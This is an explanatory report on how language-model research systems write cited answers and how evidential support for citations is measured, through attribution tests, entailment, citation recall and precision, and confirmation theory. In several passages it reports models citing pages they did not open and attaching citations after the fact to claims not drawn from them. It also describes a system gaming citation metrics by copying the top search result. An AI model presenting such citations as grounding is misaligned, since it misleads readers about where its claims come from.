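# Evidential support and faithfulness in research answers written by language models

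## How language models write research answers from sources

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or part of one. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the model retains much of the content in a form that nobody can look up. When it answers from its training alone, readers cannot tell where its statements came from. Developers have therefore connected models to search engines. A connected model can search for documents, read them, and answer with citations, usually links placed beside the sentences they support. A deep research system does this on a larger scale, using one language model or several working together to search, read and write a long cited report on request. This typically takes several minutes and sometimes tens of minutes.

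The citations in a machine-written report look like footnotes in a scholarly article. A scholar's footnote normally means that the scholar read the work and drew the statement from it, but a language model may have produced its citation in a different way.

### From the question to the cited answer

The simplest way to combine a model with documents is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of texts for the passages most similar to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of newer systems, contrasts this fixed sequence with a loop in which the model itself decides what to look for next and when it has enough. The survey divides the work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation.

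Some systems refine the user's question before they search. According to an older OpenAI developer guide, deep research in ChatGPT uses a smaller model to ask the user clarifying questions and then rewrite the request as a longer, more detailed prompt. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* documentation describes an optional stage in which the user can amend or approve a research plan before the search begins. The system can therefore research a much more specific question than the one the user typed.

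The model then writes search queries. A question like "Does a four-day week reduce staff turnover?" makes a poor query, so the model breaks it into parts: trials of shorter working weeks, figures on resignations before and after, and studies from particular countries. Shi and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. The model can write all its sub-queries at once, which is fast but means it can't use early results to improve later queries. It can write them one at a time, basing each on what the last one found, or it can explore several branches and abandon the weak ones. The number of searches varies with the task. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, gives one to three as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons.

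The queries and the search engine's ranking together determine which documents can reach the answer, and the selection can be poor. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of the system consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines) over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. In response, the company's engineers added guidance on source quality to the system's instructions.

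For each hit, the search service typically returns an address, a title and a snippet of the page's text, which can be very short. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined logs of OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 using a search tool to write 65 research reports. The median snippet was 585 characters long, about the length of a short paragraph. To see more, the model has to open the page, which OpenAI's current documentation lists as a separate action from searching the web and searching for a phrase within a page.

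Models often cite documents without opening them. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19%, and for 45 of the 65 reports it opened no page at all. On the same questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited documents, about 2%. The Sonnet figure counts only explicit requests for a full page. Anthropic's search tool also gives the model text from the results, so Sonnet had presumably seen some of the text in the other documents. Even so, a model may cite a long study after reading only a few lines of it. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that the model may then miss qualifications and contrary findings further down.

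Everything the model reads has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Long research produces more text than fits, so systems keep notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the notes in which MS-Agent, an open-source deep research system, stores its findings. Each note has an identifying code, a summary, a section for contradicting evidence, and a list of source addresses graded by quality. Such notes save space, but the system then writes the report from its own wording of the sources instead of the original text.

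The model then drafts the answer. Its notes and its training both shape each sentence, and the finished text doesn't show which parts came from which.

A system may return citations together with the text of its answer. In an example from Google's documentation, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The first of the answer's two sentences says that Spain beat England 2–1 and links to Al Jazeera. The second says that this was Spain's record fourth title and links to UEFA, the European football association. For each link, the software records the page's address and where the linked text begins and ends in the answer. It does not record which passage of the page bears on the sentence, or how.

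Anthropic's search tool supplies up to 150 characters of the source's text along with a link. The excerpt helps readers check an answer, but it may not support the whole answer. In the company's documentation, the sample answer is that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any mention of a birthplace. The full article may well mention Petoskey, but a reader has to open it to check.

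Other systems add citations after the writing is done. In the research system that Anthropic's engineers described in 2025, a separate program called the CitationAgent receives the finished report and the documents, and looks for places where citations belong. A citation added this way records a match between a sentence and a document. Even if the document supports the sentence, the citation does not by itself establish that the sentence came from the document.

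According to OpenAI's documentation, the model often consults more web pages than it cites. Developers can request the complete list of addresses, but a reader of the report normally sees only the citations.

### One model or several

In the simplest arrangement, a single model writes the queries, reads the results, and drafts the answer, with the source text and the answer in the same context window.

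Many deep research systems divide the work among agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use tools such as a search engine. Hirsch and colleagues compared leading open-source systems and found the same roles in each, under various names. A search engine retrieves pages. A *searcher* condenses them into summaries and snippets. A *researcher* uses the searcher's output to write notes with citations. An *orchestrator* assembles the notes into the final report. AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, adds a separate planner that writes the outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any searching begins, and an additional agent, the reporter, drafts one chapter at a time.

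Anthropic's 2025 system had a flatter structure. A lead agent analysed the question and saved its plan to an external memory, because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then created subagents that searched different aspects of the question in parallel. The subagents returned their findings to the lead agent, which decided whether to start more research or begin writing.

The main argument for using several agents is that together they can read more. Anthropic's engineers asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A multi-agent system found them by dividing up the work, while a single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time. On the company's internal test, a team of its models outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Those models are long out of date, and the engineers attributed most of the advantage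 to the amount of text processed. By their count, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many.

Each handover between agents can also change both the content and its link to its source. Hirsch and colleagues compare this flow of information to a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it arrives changed. When the orchestrator writes, much of its material is notes on summaries of pages. In one AI-Q run, a researcher's note paraphrased a 1992 letter to the shareholders of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and linked to it. The orchestrator reworded the note for the final report and dropped the link.

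The agents also differ in ability, because developers often use cheaper models for lower-level roles. AI-Q uses a frontier model for the planner and the orchestrator and a small model for the researcher. MS-Agent uses the full GPT-5 for the orchestrator and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of three related models, for the searcher. The model that reads the sources for a polished report can therefore be much weaker than the one that writes it, and error rates vary widely between roles.

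The two arrangements have become harder to distinguish. OpenAI's older guide directs developers to specialised deep research models. Its newer guide recommends a general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a search tool and high reasoning effort, including for long reports. Readers usually cannot tell from the finished text how many agents produced it.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. It is small enough to examine completely, which a real report with dozens of sources is not.

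A user asks whether a four-day week reduces staff turnover, meaning the share of employees who leave in a given period. Three sources are available:

- **Source A** is a six-month trial in 20 software firms in the United Kingdom. Turnover fell from 12% to 9%. The trial had no control group, that is, no comparable firms that kept the five-day week.
- **Source B** is a one-year study of 40 factories in Spain, with a control group. It found no difference in turnover.
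- **Source C** is a news article that repeats the results of A.

The system's answer contains three sentences:

| Label | Sentence in the answer | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Turnover fell by a quarter in a trial of 20 UK software firms." | A |
| S2 | "The four-day week reduced turnover at those firms." | A |
| S3 | "Four-day weeks reduce turnover." | A and C |

All three sentences cite real documents on the topic, so they look equally well founded.

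### Four questions about a cited sentence

A system can produce a fluent report in minutes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a careful reader's main effort comes afterwards, in working out which passage supports which sentence, what evidence the system left out and where the evidence conflicts. Checking whether a source backs a sentence involves several questions, and their answers can differ for the same sentence.

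**Does the source state it?** The reader can check S1 by opening A, which gives the number of firms, the country, the industry and both turnover figures. Turnover fell from 12% to 9%, a drop of three percentage points, or a quarter of the original rate.

**Does the evidence support it?** S2 goes further than S1 by claiming that the shorter week caused the fall in turnover. A's figures show that turnover fell during the trial, which is some evidence that the four-day week helped. But a worsening job market could also have kept people in their jobs, and A had no other firms for comparison, so a reader can accept every figure in A and still reasonably doubt S2.

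**Does it reflect all the evidence?** S3 is about four-day weeks in general rather than those 20 firms. It has two citations where S2 has one, but the second adds little because C only repeats A. The answer omits B, which ran longer, had a control group and found no difference. A reader who checked S3 only against A and C would not find out about B.

Neither the answer nor the documents show whether the model relied on the cited sources when it wrote any of the three sentences. Suppose the model had picked up during training the view that four-day weeks reduce turnover, would have written S3 whatever the search returned, and attached A and C because they fitted the claim. The sentence and its links would look the same.

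Hirsch and colleagues give an example from AI-Q in which the orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety and linked it to a study. Two parts of the sentence had no basis in what the other agents had passed on, yet the linked page did discuss some of those points. Hirsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already knew something about the subject, but it could also have made a plausible guess from the study's topic. In either case, a reader who compared the sentence with the page would find at least part of it confirmed and would wrongly conclude that the system had taken that part from the page during its research.

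Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several of these things, which causes confusion. Shi and colleagues use it to mean agreement between the answer and the retrieved documents. Hirsch and colleagues call an agent's output faithful if the agent's own inputs support it, even if those inputs misreport the source. They treat the correctness of citations separately, as "verifiability". Singha Roy and colleagues expect more of a faithful claim: it should hedge where the cited documents are mixed and stay narrow where the support is narrow. S1 is faithful by Shi and colleagues' standard, and S3 is unfaithful by Singha Roy and colleagues' standard, but neither judgment shows whether the model used source A at all.

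From here on, "support" refers to the relation between a claim and the evidence. A claim is any statement in the answer that can be true or false and that a reader can check on its own. A citation is "causally faithful" if the source influenced what the model wrote, and the system did not merely attach the citation afterwards to something the model would have written anyway. This report uses "faithful" alone only where a named work uses it, and explains what the word means there.

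## When a source states a claim: attribution and entailment

A cited page seldom contains the answer's sentence word for word. In the four-day-week example, source A gives two percentages but does not contain the words "fell by a quarter". A reader therefore has to compare meanings to decide whether a source states a claim, and two readers will only reach the same decision if they apply the same test.

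### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which much later work builds on. A system produces a sentence *s* and identifies the passages *P* that are supposed to support it. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

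The generic hearer is an idealised ordinary reader, and evaluators choose how confident that reader has to be. The source has to support the whole sentence. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject any sentence that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. One sample answer said that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" came from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The answer failed because the source passage named the musical but didn't give the year, even though 1945 is correct.

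Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the quality of the source from the test. They take the source as given and leave other measures to assess whether it deserves trust, so a sentence copied from a hoax website passes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is wrong. Excluding source quality makes the test practical, because annotators can apply it without knowing whether the claim is true.

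### Making a sentence stand alone

Rashkin and colleagues illustrate another difficulty with a conversation. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old."

The claim to check in that reply is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The reply itself can't be checked because "he" could be anyone, and adding only the name would leave the time unclear, since Harrison was 25 for only one year. Rashkin and colleagues call the full claim a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time it is relative to. Readers need that time for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago."

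The full sentence is an *explicature* of the short reply, a paraphrase that means on its own what the reply meant in context. The "according to" test applies to the explicature. A Wikipedia passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A reader who subtracts one date from the other will accept that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album was released.

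Some sentences have no explicature. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", a reader couldn't tell which band it meant and so would have no claim to check. The annotators therefore first read the system's output without the source and reported whether they could understand it, and only then compared it with the source. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the output.

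The source may also need its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example with a natural language inference model, which classifies one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. The model was given the source sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. It classified the pair as neutral because only the preceding sentence showed what "it" was. People have similar trouble with names. Three of Rashkin and colleagues' five annotators rejected an answer about awards given to Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, because the passage called her only "Veneman" and "she".

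### Deductive and textual entailment

The "according to" test leaves open how closely a sentence must follow from its source. The strictest standard is deductive entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim cannot be false when the passage is true. "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", because every novel is a book.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman et al., 2018) explains why deductive entailment is a poor standard for everyday reading. A contradictory text deductively entails every claim, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas. The axioms of mathematics entail theorems that are very hard to prove, so a reader can't learn whether such a theorem holds just by reading the axioms.

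Researchers in language technology therefore use a looser relation, textual entailment. In the standard definition, which Ido Dagan and colleagues published in 2009, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most probably true". Korman and colleagues give this pair as an example:

- Text: "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived."
- Hypothesis: "Some of the passengers died in the crash."

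The text would still be true if everyone had survived, so it does not deductively entail the hypothesis. Readers draw the conclusion anyway, because they assume that an author who knew of no deaths would have written "all". Adding the sentence "In fact, every passenger survived" would cancel the inference without contradicting the text. Support that is good but can be cancelled by further information is called defeasible. Textual entailment thus admits defeasible inferences by definition, so "entailed" means much less as a checking program's label than it does in logic.

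Korman and colleagues think the standard definition is too loose in one respect. Suppose John entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would infer that he most probably lost, so the definition counts "John lost the raffle" as entailed, even though he might have won. They propose that a typical reader must be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. This excludes the raffle claim. The claim about deaths in the crash still passes, so further information could overturn an entailment even under the amended definition.

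### The dispute over where textual entailment ends

In 2005 Dagan and colleagues ran the first of a series of competitions in which programs had to recognise textual entailment. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued the same year that the competition's examples needed clearer limits. They separated what a text strictly entails, what its wording conventionally implies, what a reader gathers from the author's choice of words, and what a reader adds from general knowledge. They considered only the last poorly defined, and found competition examples that fitted none of the four.

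The computer scientist Christopher Manning defended the broader task. In a 2006 talk, *Robust Textual Inference*, he described it as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. In his written reply to the three, he conceded that the limits of such inference are hard to define, but held that people recognize it when they see it.

Later work shows that people often disagree about what a text implies. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected many judgments on the same pairs of texts. The disagreements very often persisted even with more judgments and more context, which suggests that they were not just due to carelessness. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) summarises the explanations researchers have since offered: ambiguous texts, several plausible interpretations, and differences between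 annotators. The annotator profiles in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) illustrate the last of these. One annotator chose "neutral" whenever a conclusion went beyond what the text directly supported, while another accepted plausible inferences.

Training and strict instructions reduce the disagreement. Any two of Rashkin and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a source supported an output between 88% and 92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed less often with two of the paper's authors (78% of the time on one task and 86% on another), who tended to be stricter where the wording was vague. Rashkin and colleagues also had to set rules, such as when a surname is enough to identify a person. Manning was right that people can do the task, but the instructions partly determine what counts as support. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that programs should predict the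 whole spread of human judgments instead of a single verdict.

### Why deductive entailment is convenient for checking

Despite its poor fit with ordinary reading, deductive entailment has three properties that save a checker work.

Later text can cancel a textual entailment but not a logical one. If a passage logically entails a claim, it still does when combined with any other text, so a checker who has found the right passage can stop reading. With textual entailment, the checker may need to read on. Korman and colleagues quote the children's book *The Giving Tree*, in which the sentence "And the tree was happy" comes just before "But not really." A model that reads only a search snippet may see the first sentence and miss the second.

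Deductive entailment is also transitive, so if a passage entails one claim and that claim entails another, the passage entails the second claim too. Textual entailment can fail over a long chain of inferences. Korman and colleagues imagine a proof of a hundred steps in which each step obviously follows from the one before, but no ordinary reader of the first line could see that the last line follows.

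If a passage entails each of two claims, it also entails the two combined. For example, a passage that entails that a trial covered 20 firms and that the firms were British also entails that the trial covered 20 British firms. A passage that entails a combined claim also entails each part, so a checker can split a long sentence into small claims and test each one. Claims that are merely probable don't combine in this way. In a raffle with a million ticket holders and one winner, each holder very probably lost, but it is false that they all lost.

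Judge models, the language models that developers use to decide whether evidence supports a claim, don't reliably follow this logic. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) compared models' verdicts on whole sentences with their verdicts on the parts. For example, a model that labels a sentence as entailed by a text should also label every part of the sentence as entailed. GPT-4o, the most consistent of the six models tested, gave logically consistent verdicts in 87.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 74.4%. All six models are now old.

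The first property also means that checking only whether the cited passages deductively entail a claim will not reveal that an answer left out contrary evidence. If source A entails the claim, A and B together still entail it, whatever source B contains.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers score a whole answer by combining the verdicts on its sentences. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of tests that automates this scoring. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, *s₁* to *sₙ*, and *Cᵢ* is the set of passages cited for *sᵢ*. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if a natural language inference model judges that *P* entails *s*, and 0 otherwise.

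Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support:

> recall(*sᵢ*) = 1 if *Cᵢ* is not empty and φ(*Cᵢ*, *sᵢ*) = 1; otherwise 0
>
> citation recall = (recall(*s₁*) + … + recall(*sₙ*)) / *n*

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it:

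> *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *sᵢ*) = 0 and φ(*Cᵢ* without *c*, *sᵢ*) = 1
>
> precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*sᵢ*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0
>
> citation precision = the sum of precision(*c*) over all citations / the number of citations

Citation recall and citation precision detect different faults. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined human-judged versions of both in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They note that an answer citing every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and low precision.

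A hypothetical answer about the *Lord of the Rings* films shows the calculation. Page W gives the running time of *The Fellowship of the Ring* as 178 minutes, page X gives *The Two Towers* as 179, and page Y gives *The Return of the King* as 201. Page Z is about the music and gives no running times.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes." | W, Z | 1 | W |
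| "The whole trilogy runs for 558 minutes." | W, X, Y | 1 | W, X, Y |
| "Peter Jackson directed all three films." | none | 0 | none |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Four of the five citations count, so citation precision is 4/5, or 80%. The citation to page Z doesn't count because W is enough without it. None of W, X and Y supports the total alone, but all three count because the total is unsupported if any of them is missing. The sentence about the director scores 0 even though it is true and well known. Liu and colleagues would want a source even for "The Pope is Catholic," because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

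Later users have changed the rules. Gao and colleagues tolerate redundant citations, since human writers often cite several sources for an important claim. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* describes a stricter version, in which a sentence gets credit for precision only if all its citations are necessary. Under that rule, the stray citation to Z reduces the first sentence's precision score to zero. *CiteEval* (2025) argues that yes-or-no entailment is too coarse and proposes graded ratings that also account for redundancy and the source's credibility. Precision figures from different evaluations may therefore not be comparable.

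The inference model behind ALCE was trained on human entailment judgments, so its scores reflect the looser, textual relation. Its labels matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement is lower for precision partly because the model has no category for partial support. Suppose a sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page that covers the heart, another that covers cholesterol, and a third that covers both. ALCE counts the first two as irrelevant, whereas a human annotator would probably credit them with partial support.

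A system can also easily score well without giving a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly on both measures by copying out the top search result and citing it. They therefore score fluency and correctness separately.

### Hard cases

The 558 minutes in the film example come from Rashkin and colleagues, who list the claim among those that are difficult to judge. The three running times add up to 558 (178 + 179 + 201), but a reader must also know that the trilogy consists of exactly these films, and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions and not for longer editions. The passages deductively entail the total only with those premises added, so a strict judge could reject the sentence. Citation recall in the example would then fall from 67% to 33%, and citation precision from 80% to 20%, because three citations depend on that one verdict.

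Background knowledge also varies between readers. Korman and colleagues consider the text "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" and the claim "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand." New Zealanders generally know that Tauranga is in New Zealand, but most other people have never heard of it. Korman and colleagues conclude that whether a text entails a claim depends on the group of readers. A citation that is enough for specialists may therefore leave a general reader unable to confirm the claim. The simplest remedy is to state the missing fact in the answer or cite a source for it.

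In the four-day-week example, source A reports that turnover fell from 12% to 9%, and sentence S1 is "Turnover fell by a quarter in a trial of 20 UK software firms". If A's figures are exact, A deductively entails S1. If the researchers rounded them to whole numbers, the true fall could be anywhere from about a sixth (11.5% to 9.5%) to about a third (12.5% to 8.5%). Most readers would still accept S1 as a fair statement of what A reports, so it passes as textual entailment, though "about a quarter" would be safer.

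S2 and S3, which attribute the fall to the shorter week and then generalise to all workplaces, do not follow deductively from A. A judge who applies the deductive standard gives the answer a citation recall of 1/3 and a citation precision of 1/4. A lenient judge might find both claims plausible enough given A, or given C, the news article that repeats A, and would then score the answer 100% on both measures, even though the answer omits the controlled Spanish study that found no effect.

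### From "the source says so" to "it is so"

S1 passes the test in the form "According to A, turnover fell by a quarter." The answer leaves out the first three words and presents the fall as a fact. These are different claims:

1. Source A says that turnover fell by a quarter.
2. Turnover fell by a quarter.

A reader who has opened A and found the figures has established only that A states them, not that they are correct. The firms may have miscounted their leavers, or the researchers may have copied a figure wrongly or invented it.

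An entailment check tests only whether a claim follows from a passage, so it cannot show that the passage is true. Korman and colleagues distinguish inferring from believing. A reader can infer that the moon is made of cheese from "The moon is made of green cheese" without believing either statement.

The step from the first claim to the second is an inference from testimony, the philosophers' term for what others say or write. It assumes that the people behind the source are honest and competent on the matter, and new information can undermine it. If the researchers withdrew their study because they had lost the staffing records, readers would lose their reason to believe that turnover fell, although nobody would have shown that it didn't. A reader who knows the trial only from the news article in source C has to trust the journalist as well as the researchers.

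The two claims also need different checks. A reader can check what the source says by opening the page. Judging whether it is true usually takes information from elsewhere, such as who ran the trial, how they counted people who left and whether anyone has confirmed the result. A writer who hasn't checked these things can keep "according to" in the sentence, so the citation supports everything the sentence claims.

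## When evidence supports a claim without entailing it

In the four-day-week example, source A gives some reason to believe S2, the claim that the shorter week reduced turnover at the 20 British firms, but does not entail it. People often want claims like S2 from a research answer. Causal claims, forecasts and general rules almost always go further than the observations behind them, so the support their sources give is defeasible, meaning that further information could cancel it.

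The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the study of such reasoning to Aristotle, who noted that in everyday matters people rely on generalisations that hold only for the most part. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that judges reason in a similar way. Even when an agreement meets the standard definition of a contract, further facts can defeat the claim that a contract exists.

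### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock spent decades studying how further information can defeat a reason. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he calls a reason "prima facie" if it creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, if an object looks red, that is a prima facie reason to think it is red.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If the person who painted the object says it is white, the observer has evidence both for and against the conclusion.

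An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a reason and the conclusion it supports. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) gives the example of an observer who sees an object that looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. The object's appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, but the observer has no reason to think it is another colour either, because red objects also look red in red light. In general, if P is a prima facie reason for Q, an undercutting defeater is any reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were.

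A's figures are a prima facie reason to believe S2. The missing control group undercuts that reason, since a weak job market could also explain the fall, but the lack of a control group is no reason to think that the shorter week failed to help. A's figures would be 12% and 9% whether shorter hours or a weak job market caused the fall.

A rebutting defeater for S2 would instead be a reason to think that the shorter week had not reduced turnover at all. For example, comparable British software firms might have kept the five-day week and seen turnover fall from 12% to 8% over the same six months. Source B, the controlled study that found no difference in 40 Spanish factories, is a rebutting defeater for S3, the claim about four-day weeks in general. It is weaker evidence against S2, because its result may not hold in software firms.

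Rebutting evidence tends to come from another source on the same question, while undercutting evidence is often in the cited source itself, for example in its description of the trial's methods. A person or a model that has read only a search snippet with A's two percentages would not know that the trial had no control group.

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. If a reader suspects that a weak job market explains A's figures, but then finds that hiring in the industry was steady throughout the trial, the suspicion loses its basis and the figures regain some of their force. Defeat also comes in degrees. In 1994 Pollock treated a conclusion as simply defeated or undefeated, but by 2001 he held that a defeater too weak to overturn an inference can still weaken it.

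Sometimes the reasons on each side are equally good. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining and the other that it is sunny. Some researchers in artificial intelligence had defended programs that pick one conclusion at random in such cases. Pollock thinks this confuses believing with acting. The right belief is that the evidence is tied, whether or not it makes sense to act by picking at random. People who can't choose between two equally good picnic sites may as well pick one at random, but a doctor whose evidence is evenly split between two diseases should not pick a diagnosis that way, because treating the wrong one could be worse than waiting.

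### Two senses of "support"

Pollock's scheme shows whether a reason survives. Philosophers usually use probability to describe how strong a reason is, and the word "support" then has two meanings. Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* illustrates them with the statement that experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity. This could mean that the theory is now almost certain, or that a particular finding made it more credible than before.

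Write P(*h* | *e*) for the probability of a hypothesis *h* given evidence *e*, and let *k* be everything already known. The two senses are:

> Incremental support: P(*h* | *e* and *k*) > P(*h* | *k*)
>
> Absolute support: P(*h* | *e* and *k*) > *b*, where *b* is a chosen threshold

Salmon wants *b* to be close to 1, while Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (1992), allow any number above 0.5.

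Evidence can provide incremental support without absolute support, or absolute support without incremental support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a population of 100,000 have the disease, and that the test is positive for 99 of them and for 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 5,094 people who test positive, or 1.9%, have the disease. A positive result thus raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 1.9%, which is incremental support without absolute support. The probability that the patient does not have the disease falls from 99.9% to 98.1%, so that claim remains very probable even though the test counts against it.

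Absolute support alone is therefore a poor test of a citation. In the earlier film example, the page about the music never mentions Peter Jackson. The claim that he directed all three films is highly probable given that page, but it is just as probable without it.

Even specialists have confused the two senses of "support". Karl Popper claimed to have found a contradiction in the theory of Rudolf Carnap, whose 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability* was the most thorough treatment of the subject. In Popper's example, a die is thrown, and learning that the result is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The information supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. Salmon explains that this is a contradiction only if "supports" changes its meaning partway through the argument.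 Carnap later admitted that the book's first edition had mixed the two senses.

If a finding incrementally supports a claim by raising its probability, the absence of that finding must lower that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of a parent's guilt. The psychiatrist would also have taken a denial as evidence of guilt, reasoning that the child was afraid to tell the truth. The report and the denial cannot both raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, anyone who cites a fall in turnover as support for S2 has to accept that a trial with no fall would have counted against it.

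### How a control group changes the strength of evidence

One common measure of incremental support is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

> likelihood ratio = P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)
>
> new odds of *h* = old odds of *h* × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader initially gives S2 a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The reader estimates that a fall like the one in A had a 70% chance of occurring if the shorter week reduces turnover at such firms. Because turnover varies so much with the job market, the reader gives the fall a 40% chance even if the shorter week makes no difference. The likelihood ratio is 70/40, or 1.75, which raises the odds of S2 to 1.75 to 1, a probability of 64%.

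Suppose A had also included comparable firms on a five-day week, and their turnover had stayed at 12%. A gap of this size between the two groups might again have a 70% chance of occurring if the shorter week works, but perhaps only a 5% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 14, and the probability of S2 rises to 93%. The turnover figures for the firms with the shorter week are the same in both versions, but the control group makes the result hard to explain unless the shorter week works.

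These estimates are invented, but they show how an undercutting defeater makes the evidence more likely if the claim is false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Source A as it stands gives S2 some incremental support, but leaves its probability well below any threshold at which the answer could state without qualification that the four-day week reduced turnover.

Philosophers disagree about how best to measure the strength of evidence, and the choice of measure can change which evidence counts as stronger. The positive test above raises the probability of a disease by only 1.8 percentage points, but multiplies it by 19. Evidence that raises the probability of another claim from 50% to 60% adds ten points, but multiplies it by only 1.2. This second piece of evidence is much stronger if strength is the difference between the two probabilities, but much weaker if it is their ratio.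 A statement that one source supports a claim "more strongly" than another is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which measure the writer is using.

### The chess tournament

Section 2 explained that whatever entails a claim also entails its consequences, and whatever entails several claims separately also entails their combination. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1945) proposed that support should behave in much the same way, and he set out several conditions that any definition of confirmation had to meet. Under one of them, the special consequence condition, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. Hempel thought this was obvious, because a consequence asserts no more than the hypothesis does.

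Carnap showed with a small example that incremental support does not work this way. Ten people play in a chess tournament, and each has the same chance of winning.

| | Local players | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five of the ten players come from out of town, so the probability that an out-of-towner wins is 1/2. We then learn that a woman has won. Three of the five women come from out of town, so the probability rises to 3/5. This evidence therefore supports the claim "an out-of-towner wins".

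If an out-of-towner wins, then an out-of-towner or a senior wins. Before the news, this weaker claim had a probability of 7/10, because only the three local juniors would have made it false. Two of the five women are local juniors and the other three are senior out-of-towners, so the news lowers the probability to 3/5. The news therefore supports the claim that an out-of-towner wins but counts against a consequence of that claim. It also supports "a senior wins" by itself, raising its probability from 1/2 to 3/5, the same increase as for "an out-of-towner wins".

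The result depends on which players the news eliminates. The two local senior men and the two out-of-town junior men would each have made the weaker claim true in only one way, and the news eliminates all four because they are men. The three remaining players who would make it true are both seniors and out-of-towners, so they account for the rise in the probability of each separate claim.

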